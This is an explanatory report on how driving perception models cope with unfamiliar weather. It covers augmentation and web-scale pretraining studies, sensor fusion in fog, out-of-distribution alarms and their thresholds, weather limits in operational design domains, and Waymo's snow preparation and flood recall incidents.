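Every augmentation method did worse on the new set. Training with patches of noise kept only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix and DeepAugment, which use much more varied alterations, kept more than half. Five other networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation didn't consistently do worse, so the new set probably isn't harder in general.

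The averages also combine very different results for individual corruptions. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on one wave pattern from 79% to 48%, but on dark sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%. A slightly different choice of ten corruptions could therefore have made the methods look much better or much worse. Mintun and colleagues give glare as an example of a corruption that could cause a driving system to fail even if it scores well on standard tests.

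Their results still support training on varied alterations. Adding many unrelated alterations raised the error much less than adding a few relevant ones lowered it. A developer who doesn't know which disturbances a system will face can therefore include many kinds of alteration with little loss of accuracy, and each one may help with a range of similar disturbances.

### Real blur and foreign shops

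Hendrycks and colleagues used their 1,000 naturally blurry photographs to check whether results on simulated blur carry over to real blur. Nine versions of ResNet-50 ranked in nearly the same order on both, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Every method that improved accuracy on simulated blur also improved it on real blur. Adversarial training on tiny pixel changes, the only method that reduced accuracy on simulated blur, also reduced it on real blur. Simulated blur was therefore a good guide for choosing a method, although it overstated the gains.

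This is consistent with Mintun's results, because simulated blur closely resembles real blur. It is weaker evidence about weather that software simulates poorly, such as spray behind a lorry.

A second experiment by the same team involved a change that altering pixels can't imitate. They trained networks to recognise types of business, such as bakeries and car washes, from pictures of shop fronts taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019. They then changed the camera, the year or the country:

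| Training | Familiar conditions | Older camera | Pictures from 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
| Painted images | 29.9% | 31.3% | 30.2% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.1% |

Changing the camera or the year hardly affected the error rate, but it roughly doubled in France, and no augmentation method changed the error rate there by more than three points. French shops have different architecture and window displays, which a network can't learn from distorted pictures of American ones.

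Winter changes both the quality of the image and what appears in it. Falling snow degrades the image, and training on images with general alterations can partly prepare a network for that. Winter also brings snowploughs, high banks of snow beside the road and people in bulky coats, and a network has to learn what these look like from pictures that contain them.

### Removing a whole style from web-scale data

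CLIP and similar networks learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. They do well on drawings, paintings and sketches, while networks trained only on ImageNet's photographs do badly on them. CLIP-like networks therefore seemed to have overcome the limits described above, but the web contains many drawings, so their training data does too. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested how much of CLIP's success came from having such images in its training data.

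They started with LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million. They labelled thousands of images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Keeping only images that the classifiers were very sure about gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They used the same classifiers to clean the test sets, many of which also contained the wrong kind of image. Then they trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images:

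| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions kept less than half of its accuracy on them, although it was slightly better on photographs. Only an estimated 8% to 14% of the random web images were renditions, and many others were ambiguous, yet training on this mix gave almost the same accuracy as training on 13 million clear renditions.

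The loss was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so collecting more photographs did not make up for the missing style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for larger sets but could not test it. The photograph classifier was right on about 98% of validation images, so roughly a million of the 57 million may not have been clean photographs. If some of those were drawings, the true loss could be larger.

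Training on photographs still helped. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance for tests with hundreds of classes, and networks trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. If the same holds for driving, a network trained on a lot of clear-weather data would need only a modest number of snowy examples. That fits the impulse-noise experiment, where a small share of relevant images was enough.

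Networks with pretrained features, some of them from CLIP, did well in driving tests in snow and darkness, but they may have benefited from seeing similar conditions in pretraining. To find out how much this exposure helped, researchers would have to remove snowy images from the pretraining data and train CLIP again.

### Six distortions that are rare on the web

Researchers can try to invent unfamiliar images instead of removing familiar ones from the training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argued that ImageNet-C no longer tests models on anything new, because web collections already contain blurry, noisy, snowy and heavily compressed pictures. They designed six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, and applied them to photographs from 16 classes.

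Several kinds of evidence suggest that these distortions are less familiar. A search of LAION easily turned up images like those in ImageNet-C. Image features in the new test also differed more from LAION's (an FID of about 70) than those in ImageNet-C did (about 40). Models also did worse on the new test, though that may only be because its distortions destroy more information. Photo mosaics and digital "glitch" art exist online, so the distortions are probably rare rather than absent.

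To check how much information was left, the researchers took a large vision transformer pretrained on two billion web images and trained it further on more than 336,000 distorted pictures. The table shows its accuracy before and after, and how the best of the tested models compared with the best human participant:

| Distortion | Before | After | Best model against best person |
|---|---|---|---|
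| Mosaic of small pictures with matching colours | 45.2% | 80.6% | Similar |
| Picture rebuilt from bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | Similar |
| Shifted strips and colours | 69.8% | 96.8% | Similar |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model much better |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model much better |
| Pieces of other pictures stuck on top | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model much better |

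The model had already trained on two billion images, but exposure to the exact distortion still raised its accuracy from about 57% to 88%, averaged over the six distortions. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and about 30 points of the loss came from unfamiliarity.

The comparison with people is more encouraging. The researchers tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory. In 2018, people had clearly beaten networks on most distortions. In this test, the best models matched the best person on three of the new distortions and were far ahead on the other three, although people still did better on the strongest vertical lines. This is strong evidence against the view that networks can handle only what they have trained on. Models have improved since this test, so the scores probably understate current models' abilities.

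The comparison may not carry over to driving, because it uses the best model for each distortion, while a car has to rely on one system for everything. Each picture also shows one main object from 16 classes, and recognizing it is much easier than finding every pedestrian in a busy street. The shapes and stuck-on pieces are perhaps the closest to wet snow or dirt on a lens, but real dirt also stays in place from frame to frame and can completely hide a small, distant person.

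The models and the people also made different mistakes. The researchers measured the overlap with a score that is 1 when two observers are right and wrong on the same images and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Between models and people, it ranged from 0 to 0.4. A model can therefore equal a person's accuracy and still miss objects that a person would notice. An engineer who finds a snowy picture easy to recognize can't assume that the model will get it right.

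### What counts as unforeseen

Researchers could be fairly confident that a drawing or a foggy picture was new to a network trained only on ImageNet, but they usually can't be when a model has been trained on billions of web images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that models such as CLIP were probably trained on most of the conditions in existing tests and that researchers need harder tests. A model may score well on a standard snow test only because its training data included many images of snow.

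If a car drives well in snow, its passengers don't care whether the model trained on snow, so a company has good reason to train on as many conditions as it can. But if the model succeeds because it has seen millions of snowy pictures, its success is little evidence that it can handle something much rarer, such as volcanic ash.

Web images can teach a camera network what a condition looks like even if the driving data doesn't include it. The web has many photographs of flooded streets, for example, so a pretrained network may well recognise a flood. But those photographs rarely come with lidar scans, the depth of the water or a record of what a careful driver did next. Lidar and radar networks therefore need recordings from their own sensors, and a planner needs examples of the right response or rules for choosing it.

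Robustness to new combinations of familiar conditions is harder to judge. A training set may contain night, snow, roadworks and a police officer directing traffic, but never all four together. The driving experiments gave mixed results on such combinations, so having each part in the training data makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Developers can partly measure how far robustness extends by leaving whole conditions out of training and then testing on them. Mintun and colleagues suggest splitting kinds of corruption, like examples in a dataset, into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing. If each kind counts as one example, the 15 in ImageNet-C are a very small sample. A car company could leave out hail, sleet and low sun in turn and measure how much performance in each condition drops. For a network with web-scale pretraining, a strict version of this test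 requires filtering the condition out of the pretraining data and training again from scratch, which is expensive. The method also can't measure performance in conditions that nobody has recorded.

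## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and limiting where the car drives

Engineers also add safeguards for conditions that training doesn't cover. They can combine sensors that fail in different kinds of weather, build alarms that detect unfamiliar conditions, and keep the car off the road when the weather is too bad. These safeguards also need data, either to train them or to set their limits.

### Sensors that fail in different weather

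Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, so that a camera, for example, can compensate when fog prevents a lidar from detecting objects. Clear-weather data is poorly suited to training a network to do this because the sensors' readings nearly always match. The network can learn that lidar points appear wherever the camera shows a car, which is no longer true in fog.

Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, designed a network for this problem. They drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland with cameras, lidar, radar and a gated camera. A gated camera flashes infrared laser light and opens its shutter after a short delay, which keeps out light scattered back by nearby fog. Even on winter drives in northern Europe, they collected only about 1,000 labelled frames of dense fog (visibility below 100 m), compared with 5,500 clear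 ones. They trained the network only on the clear frames and kept the bad-weather frames for testing.

The network has one branch for each sensor, and the branches exchange information at several stages. To help it decide which sensor to trust, the software computes the entropy of each small patch of the data:

ρ = −Σᵢ pᵢ·ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels in the patch with brightness i. A uniform grey patch has an entropy of 0, and a patch split evenly between two brightness levels has ln 2, or about 0.69. Fog makes a camera image more uniform, so its entropy falls and the network can give it less weight. Entropy is only a rough guide, because random speckle has high entropy but carries no useful information. During training, the team also switched off sensors at random, which taught the network to work without them.

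The table shows average precision for the cars that were hardest to see:

| Method | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion guided by entropy | 79.5 | 84.9 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| Same network without entropy | 77.8 | 79.6 | 73.9 | 70.5 |
| Simple late fusion | 69.5 | 76.5 | 63.2 | 67.5 |
| Camera alone | 67.8 | 70.4 | 75.0 | 67.0 |
| Lidar alone | 54.6 | 51.9 | 24.6 | 46.8 |
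| Radar alone | 8.2 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 10.4 |

Simple late fusion, which combines the sensors' features just before drawing the boxes, scored almost 12 points lower than the camera alone in dense fog, because the failing lidar made the whole system worse. The entropy-guided network avoided this loss, but it beat the camera by only 1.7 points in dense fog, compared with about 11 points in clear weather and in snow or rain.

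The camera scored higher in dense fog than in clear weather, probably because the foggy scenes were easier, as they seem to have been in ACDC. The table is therefore useful only for comparing methods in the same weather.

*SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2025) used the same dataset and the same four types of sensor. Its network learns to rely more on lidar at short range and more on radar at long range. For pedestrians 50 to 80 m away in fog, it scored 34.3, compared with 17.1 for the best method that used only a camera and lidar. Adding radar to the camera and lidar raised the score for distant pedestrians from 28.6 to 35.0 by day but hardly changed it at night. Adding the gated camera as well raised the night score from 21.0 to 26.9. The training data apparently included bad weather, so these results don't show how well the network would work in weather it wasn't trained on.

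An extra sensor can still make newer systems worse. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) added a camera to two detectors that used lidar and radar. When snow, rain or fog completely obscured the image, the camera lowered one detector's score from 38.8 to 25.4. The researchers then trained a small network to estimate how reliable each part of the image was, using recordings they had labelled as clear, partly obscured or fully obscured. This brought the score back to 38.4, and with clear images the detector scored 72.2, compared with 68.8 without a camera. The labels were essential, because when the network had to learn reliability from detection errors alone, both detectors did worse than with no reliability estimate. The network could therefore still misjudge images obscured by a kind of dirt that is missing from the labelled recordings.

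### Detecting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data, so that the car can respond before the model makes a serious mistake. The simplest method flags an input when the model's highest class probability falls below a threshold. This often fails because networks can assign a very high probability to a class even for images unlike any in their training data.

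The probabilities also omit useful information. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between those scores. Raw scores of (5, 2, 2) and (3, 0, 0) both give the first class a probability of 91%. The energy score, ln Σ exp(raw score), is 5.1 in the first case and 3.1 in the second, so it can show that the second image matched every class less well.

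Training an alarm on examples of unfamiliar images, called outliers, can also improve it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) studied how varied these outliers need to be. Many alarms reject every outlier in the training set but disagree about other outliers, just as two pedestrian detectors can agree in thin fog and disagree in thick fog. Each new kind of outlier can rule out some bad alarms. The researchers proved that adding new kinds never raises their upper limit on the error, and may lower it. Their method, diverseMix, creates new outliers by blending pairs of existing ones, with more weight on the one the network is worse at rejecting.

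The alarms' thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, and the test measured the share of outliers that each alarm missed. On small photographs in ten classes, confidence alone missed 59.0% and diverseMix missed 1.9%. On larger photographs in 200 classes, confidence alone missed 60.9% and diverseMix missed 53.1%. So an alarm that catches nearly all outliers on an easy test can miss more than half on a harder one. Using fewer outlier images hardly changed the results, but using fewer categories of outlier made them clearly worse.

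These tests used new kinds of objects and textures, not bad weather. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) distinguish new objects, which usually affect part of an image, from changes in weather or light, which affect all of it. To detect a change in weather, they suggest comparing the image's internal features with those of the training images, for example by measuring the distance to the nearest ones.

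They also point out that a condition stops being unfamiliar once it is in the training data. If a company adds foggy images to its training data, the alarm may stay silent in fog even if the detector still misses many pedestrians. The car therefore needs a separate check on how well it can see.

Many alarms for unfamiliar conditions are themselves trained networks, with the same weaknesses as the model they monitor. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves learned alarms out of its method for this reason. Such an alarm would need its own training and safety evidence, and its own stated operating conditions.

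### When several detectors agree on a mistake

Another approach is to run several detectors and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested this with five detectors and a stop sign. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of the detectors' probabilities for the sign. If the five outputs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.40, so the detectors clearly disagree. For a safe stop, they required a mean of at least 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance.

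The team ran 972 simulated scenarios in the first round, covering every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction. Thick fog and low light increased disagreement the most.

They then made two runs with a real car, with a person partly blocking the sign. At 10 mph, the mean probability fell suddenly from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 m away, then recovered. Disagreement rose sharply at the same moment, so it would have worked as a warning. At 25 mph, the car needed 19 m to stop, but at that distance all five detectors gave the sign a probability near zero. The mean did not reach 0.75 until the car was about 13 m away.

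In the faster run, the standard deviation was also close to zero, as it would be on a road with no stop sign, so no threshold on disagreement could have separated the two cases. The five detectors had all trained on COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Detectors trained on different data or using different sensors would probably share fewer mistakes, but they could still all miss a heavily obscured sign.

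### Missed alarms and needless stops

A more sensitive alarm misses less danger but stops the car more often for no reason. The balance depends on how rare the danger is. Bijelic and colleagues cite a figure of 0.01% for the share of typical North American driving that takes place in thick fog. In a million minutes of driving, or about 16,700 hours, that is 100 minutes of thick fog. Suppose that an alarm makes one decision a minute and that engineers can choose between three settings:

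| Setting | Foggy minutes caught | Clear minutes flagged | Fog missed | Needless stops | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 98% | 5% | 2 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Cautious about stopping | 60% | 0.001% | 40 | 10 | 86% |

The sensitive setting flags 5% of familiar conditions, the rate Yao and colleagues allowed in their tests. It would stop the car needlessly about every 20 minutes, which is too often for passengers to accept. The medium setting would do so about every 17 hours of driving.

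Moving from the bottom row to the middle one catches 30 more minutes of fog but adds 990 needless stops, or 33 for each extra minute caught. Moving from the middle row to the top one adds about 6,100 needless stops for each extra minute. If missing a minute of fog is as bad as 500 needless stops, the medium setting is the best of the three.

Engineers can cut false alarms by requiring two alarms in a row. If errors were independent, this would reduce the sensitive setting's false alarms from 5% to 0.25% and still catch 96% of the fog. But errors tend to persist, because whatever caused them is often still there a moment later. The car can also slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarms continue, which makes a false alarm less disruptive.

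Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured a similar trade-off for ordinary object detection. They wanted a detector to miss no more than 20% of objects on average in each kind of weather. Using a method called conformal risk control, they chose the highest confidence threshold for which

(n·R̂ + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.2

where n is the number of labelled images from that weather and R̂ is the average share of objects missed in them. The added 1 treats the next image as if the detector missed everything in it. With 99 images, R̂ can be at most 19.2%. The method then guarantees an average miss rate of no more than 20% on new images, provided that they come from the same conditions.

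With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the detector met the target in fog, rain, snow and sand with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, on images from BDD100K, meeting the target meant 43 to 117 false alarms per image. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector would have missed 28% to 36% of the objects at night. A planner could hardly use a list with a hundred false objects in every image, so the choice of threshold can't make up for a weak detector at night.

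The team also proposed letting engineers choose the price directly. Let λ be the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and p the probability that a box contains a real object. Keeping the box has an expected cost of 1 − p, and dropping it costs λp, so the detector should keep it when

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 9, it keeps every box that is at least 10% likely to be real. This requires accurate probabilities. The researchers estimate these from labelled driving images, so they could be wrong in weather very different from that in the images. The separate thresholds also require the car to know which weather it is in, and the team's attempts to estimate this from camera images failed to pick out fog.

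### Do multimodal models know what they cannot see?

A vision-language model could in theory use all the sensor data to detect that the lidar is useless in the current fog. ObsDriveBench, the test by Yan and colleagues in which most models readily chose cautious actions, also measures this ability directly. Some questions specify an object and a sensor, and the model has to classify the object as fully visible, partly visible or invisible to that sensor. Others are about which sensor gives the most reliable view, or whether the sensors agree.

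| Model | Visible to a given sensor? | Most reliable sensor | Do the sensors agree? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 19.4% | 59.4% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5% | 27.7% | 82.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.3% | 34.3% | 60.5% | 43.7% |
| Same model after special training | 66.3% | 46.6% | 81.0% | 65.3% |

Random guessing among three levels of visibility would score about 33%, so GPT-5 did only a little better than chance. Bad weather wasn't the main reason, since on the same questions Gemini scored 56% in normal weather and 57% in fog, and GPT-5 scored 40% and 38%. The researchers had turned the lidar and radar data into overhead pictures, which general models have probably rarely encountered. Gemini scored 64% for the camera but only 43% for lidar.

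Yan and colleagues raised the small Qwen model's average to 55.0% by training it on questions about normal weather, and then to 65.3% by training it further on questions about bad weather. But the training and test questions came from the same collection of recordings, so the model may do less well with other sensors.

Another concern is that the labelling process may have raised Gemini's own score. Two AI models wrote the first version of the labels, Gemini refined it, and people then checked the questions.

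### Writing weather limits

An operational design domain sets out in advance where and when an automated driving system may operate, whereas the safeguards described so far have to work while the car is driving. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) follows the industry standard SAE J3016 in listing roads, traffic, places, weather, light and visibility among the domain's conditions.

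A useful weather limit needs a measurable number that the car can check, such as "visibility of at least 150 m" rather than "no heavy fog". Defining Operational Conditions notes that the limits for single conditions can be obvious, but the links between conditions are very hard to define in advance, especially for something as complex as weather.

Speed shows how conditions interact. The car must be able to stop within the distance R at which it reliably detects an obstacle, so with a delay of half a second before braking,

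0.5v + v²/(2μg) ≤ R

This gives the following maximum speeds:

| Reliable detection distance | Dry road (μ = 0.7) | Wet road (μ = 0.4) | Packed snow (μ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 51 mph | 40 mph | 29 mph |
| 20 m | 30 mph | 24 mph | 18 mph |

A single visibility limit and a single speed limit can't cover all the conditions in this table. For example, a rule of "at least 50 m and at most 40 mph" is safe on the wet road but not on the snow. The detection distance also has to come from testing the car's own detector in each type of weather, so the limit is only as reliable as the test data.

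Operators can use forecasts to keep cars parked when a storm is coming, but a forecast usually covers a wide area. Bijelic and colleagues found that extreme weather was local and changed very quickly, so a car can meet a fog bank on a day forecast to be clear. Measurements on the road can provide some of the missing local detail. The team's test car carried a small weather station and a road friction sensor, and roadside stations can supply similar data. Degradation detection, which Tesla also uses, is meant to identify when the car can no longer rely on its sensors.

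### Leaving the domain safely

If the weather gets worse during a trip, the car may no longer meet its conditions for driving. A human driver can then take over. If nobody is available, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which is often a controlled slowdown, according to *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025). The manoeuvre should end in a minimal-risk condition, such as a stop in a lay-by. Stopping in the lane is simpler, but in fog the next driver may not see the car in time.

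The car doesn't always have to stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) explains that monitoring can be used to restrict how the car drives before normal operation becomes unsafe, and that the abilities the car needs to keep depend on the fault. A car with a weakened camera might continue slowly to the next exit, which is usually safer than stopping on a motorway.

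All of this depends on the car recognising the conditions. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) uses heavy snowfall as an example and suggests tracking how reliably the car detects it and how often the manoeuvre succeeds. If the car recognises 95% of cases and completes 98% of the manoeuvres it starts, about 93% of cases end safely. Even if every manoeuvre succeeded, the car would drive on in the 5% of cases it missed.

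*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a car that can still drive outside its domain but could not perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre if something failed. It also describes the risk that a car near the limit could switch repeatedly in and out of its domain. Engineers can reduce this switching by using two limits, for example by ending automated driving when visibility falls below 150 m and allowing it again only above 200 m.

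### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the safety standard that covers performance limits such as bad weather, sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Light rain in which the car has passed its tests | An unusual cloud pattern that nobody has tested and that causes no trouble |
| Hazardous | Dense fog in which the detector misses pedestrians | A combination of spray and low sun that nobody has thought to test |

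Developers try to make both hazardous groups as small as possible. For a known hazard, they can improve the system or exclude the condition from the operational design domain. They can't write a rule for an unknown hazard, so they first have to find it through varied test drives, simulation and reports from cars in use.

Collecting diverse data reveals hazards that nobody had considered, and training on it can make some scenarios safe, including a few that the developers never knew were dangerous. But retraining also changes how the model behaves in other scenarios. Several detectors trained on simulated fog got worse in clear weather, so a scenario that was safe before an update may need testing again.

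No amount of testing can show that the unknown hazardous group is empty. If a hazard affects a share p of drives, the chance that n independent drives all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After a million drives without the hazard, its true rate could therefore still plausibly be as high as three in a million. At that rate, a fleet would meet it about 300 times in 100 million drives. The calculation assumes that future drives resemble past ones, so a million drives in Arizona would provide almost no evidence about the danger of black ice.

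Developers can roughly estimate the chance that the next drive will bring a kind of scenario they haven't recorded before. If 40 kinds of scenario appear exactly once in 10,000 recorded drives, the Good-Turing estimate of that chance is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. The estimate doesn't show whether the new kinds are dangerous, and it depends on how finely developers divide scenarios into kinds.

### Does restriction just avoid the problem?

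One objection to weather limits is that they don't solve the problem of driving in bad weather. When a taxi service stops for snow, people who need a ride can't use it, and some will drive themselves on slippery roads. Parked cars also collect no recordings of driving in the weather the model most needs to learn to handle. A company that can keep excluding difficult conditions may have less reason to improve its system.

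Restricting where its cars drive is often the only measure a company can take on the day it discovers a problem. If it learns in the morning that its cars drive into floodwater, it can keep them away from flooded areas by the afternoon. Waymo has used restrictions in response to flooding. Collecting new data, labelling it, retraining the model and testing the result usually takes much longer, and the new model may still fail.

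The reply is convincing for hazards that someone can recognise in time. A company can also make restriction less of a drawback by having trained people drive its cars in the excluded weather to record it, then lifting the limit when tests support it. But restriction does little against a hazard that nobody has identified or a fog bank that no forecast or sensor picks up. In those cases the car still depends on what its model has learned, so better training is still necessary, though weather limits can allow more time for it.

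## Waymo and Tesla vehicles in real bad weather

Waymo already uses weather limits on where and when its driverless taxis operate to gain time to train them for harder conditions. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system whose users have to watch the road and take over when it can't cope. Cars from both companies have failed in bad weather, but in very different ways.

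### Preparing for snow

Waymo's October 2025 company post, *Creating an all-weather Driver*, describes how Waymo prepares its cars for winter. The cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Engineers used closed courses to test how the cars respond when they lose traction on ice, which would be dangerous to try in traffic. They used simulation for rare events, such as the previous winter's heavy snow in New Orleans, which Waymo calls a once-in-a-century event.

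Waymo says its software can distinguish between snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. When it detects lower traction, it adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking. A planner that receives only boxes and lane lines needs this kind of extra input. Each car also shares what it measures with the rest of the fleet in the city, so a car that slips on a bridge could help the next one slow down in time. Heaters and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear.

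The post gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the software mistakes black ice for a wet road. It also doesn't give the snow depth or visibility at which the cars stop driving.

Waymo develops one driving system for all its cities and expects lessons from one place to help in others. Denver's warm, dry 2025–26 winter soon tested this plan. Waymo released a video of its cars driving in snow there, according to Westword. It also told Denver7 that data from snowier cities would prepare the whole fleet for harsher conditions (*Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, 2026). Snow on a lens probably looks much the same in Michigan and Colorado, but streets, hills and snow clearing differ between cities. Waymo was also studying these differences, according to PhillyVoice. Its Philadelphia video showed a freshly ploughed street with a light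 dusting of snow, while its cars faced harder conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit.

Outside experts questioned how easily the system would adapt. Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive that moving to places with profoundly different weather has big implications for safety, and that Waymo needs data from all four seasons. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University warned that robotaxis could struggle with signs and lane markings partly hidden by snow, according to SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming*. A stored map can show where the lanes are under the snow, but human drivers often follow the tracks of earlier cars instead. A robotaxi that keeps strictly to its map could therefore end up beside a car that is half in its lane.

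### Public rides in a snowy city

Waymo began offering public rides in Denver on 1 September 2026, at first only to selected users of its app (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). It opened in San Diego and Tampa at about the same time, which brought its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

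Denver, where Waymo offers driverless rides, gets about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year. Nashville, the coldest city Waymo served before Denver, gets less than five. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* notes that the company did not say whether its cars would drive in Denver's snow. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a driverless Waymo carrying a passenger through snow there. Waymo's service in Denver therefore isn't evidence that it carries passengers while snow is falling or lying on the road.

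Waymo is planning services in more cities with cold winters. It has begun preparing for one in Minneapolis (Waymo, 2025) and plans to start another in Munich in late 2027. In the European Union, regulators must approve a car's weather limits as part of its operational design domain, and the car must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre when it reaches the edge of that domain.

### Driving into floodwater

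Floods have so far caused Waymo more visible trouble than snow. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and still drove in. The water swept it into a creek, according to AJC (2026), Atlanta's daily newspaper. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo described the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On faster roads, a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, which The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) interpreted as Waymo's whole US fleet. Waymo owns all the cars, so it could apply the interim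 remedy itself.

On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. The remedy did not teach the cars to stop for deep water. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall four days after the incident.

Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, so the right choice depends on the depth. Water pushes up on a car with a force equal to the weight of the water the car displaces. If no water leaks in, the greatest friction force the tyres can provide is roughly

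F = μ(m − ρAh)g

where μ is the friction coefficient, m is the car's mass, ρ is the density of water, A is the area of the car's underside, h is the height of the water above the underside and g is gravity. For a car of 2,200 kg with an underside of 9 m², 12 cm of water above the underside carries about half the weight and so halves the grip. At about 24 cm, the car floats. In flowing water it can slide sideways well before that, because the current pushes against it while its grip is falling.

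A camera or lidar can detect the surface of muddy water but not the road beneath it, so training on more pictures of floods would not be enough for a car to measure the depth reliably. A detailed map of the road's height could help, because the car could compare the mapped height with the water level at the edge of the flood. It could also check how far up other vehicles' wheels the water reaches.

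In its 11 May 2026 letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, NHTSA listed the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report describing one. As of early December 2026, no final remedy appears to be public.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo also updated its cars' software so that they recognise freeway construction zones better and slow down when they might be in one, and began returning to freeways on 25 June 2026. In November, California temporarily barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which three cars entered an active construction zone. If those cars already had the update, it was not sufficient.

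### A second flood, in Atlanta

The interim remedy for floods failed within a month. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that on 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. According to The Next Web, the streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo told AJC that these alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring, but the other inputs evidently didn't keep the car away from the water either.

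A journalist from the newspaper was riding in another Waymo taxi that afternoon. Her trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times. The first time, it drove into a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety. A minimal-risk manoeuvre works only if the car can recognise a safe place to stop. If it can't judge which water is too deep, pulling over can be as risky as driving on.

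The newspaper also asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main, but the company did not answer. Weather controls can't predict a burst main, so the car would have to recognise the danger and stop by itself.

Waymo then halted service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. It was also updating its software for detecting flooded roads, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*.

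### Pausing the service

By November 2026, Waymo was suspending service across whole regions when storms arrived. On 18 November, it stopped its Bay Area service because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The pause covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay, as the local site Focal News reported in *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

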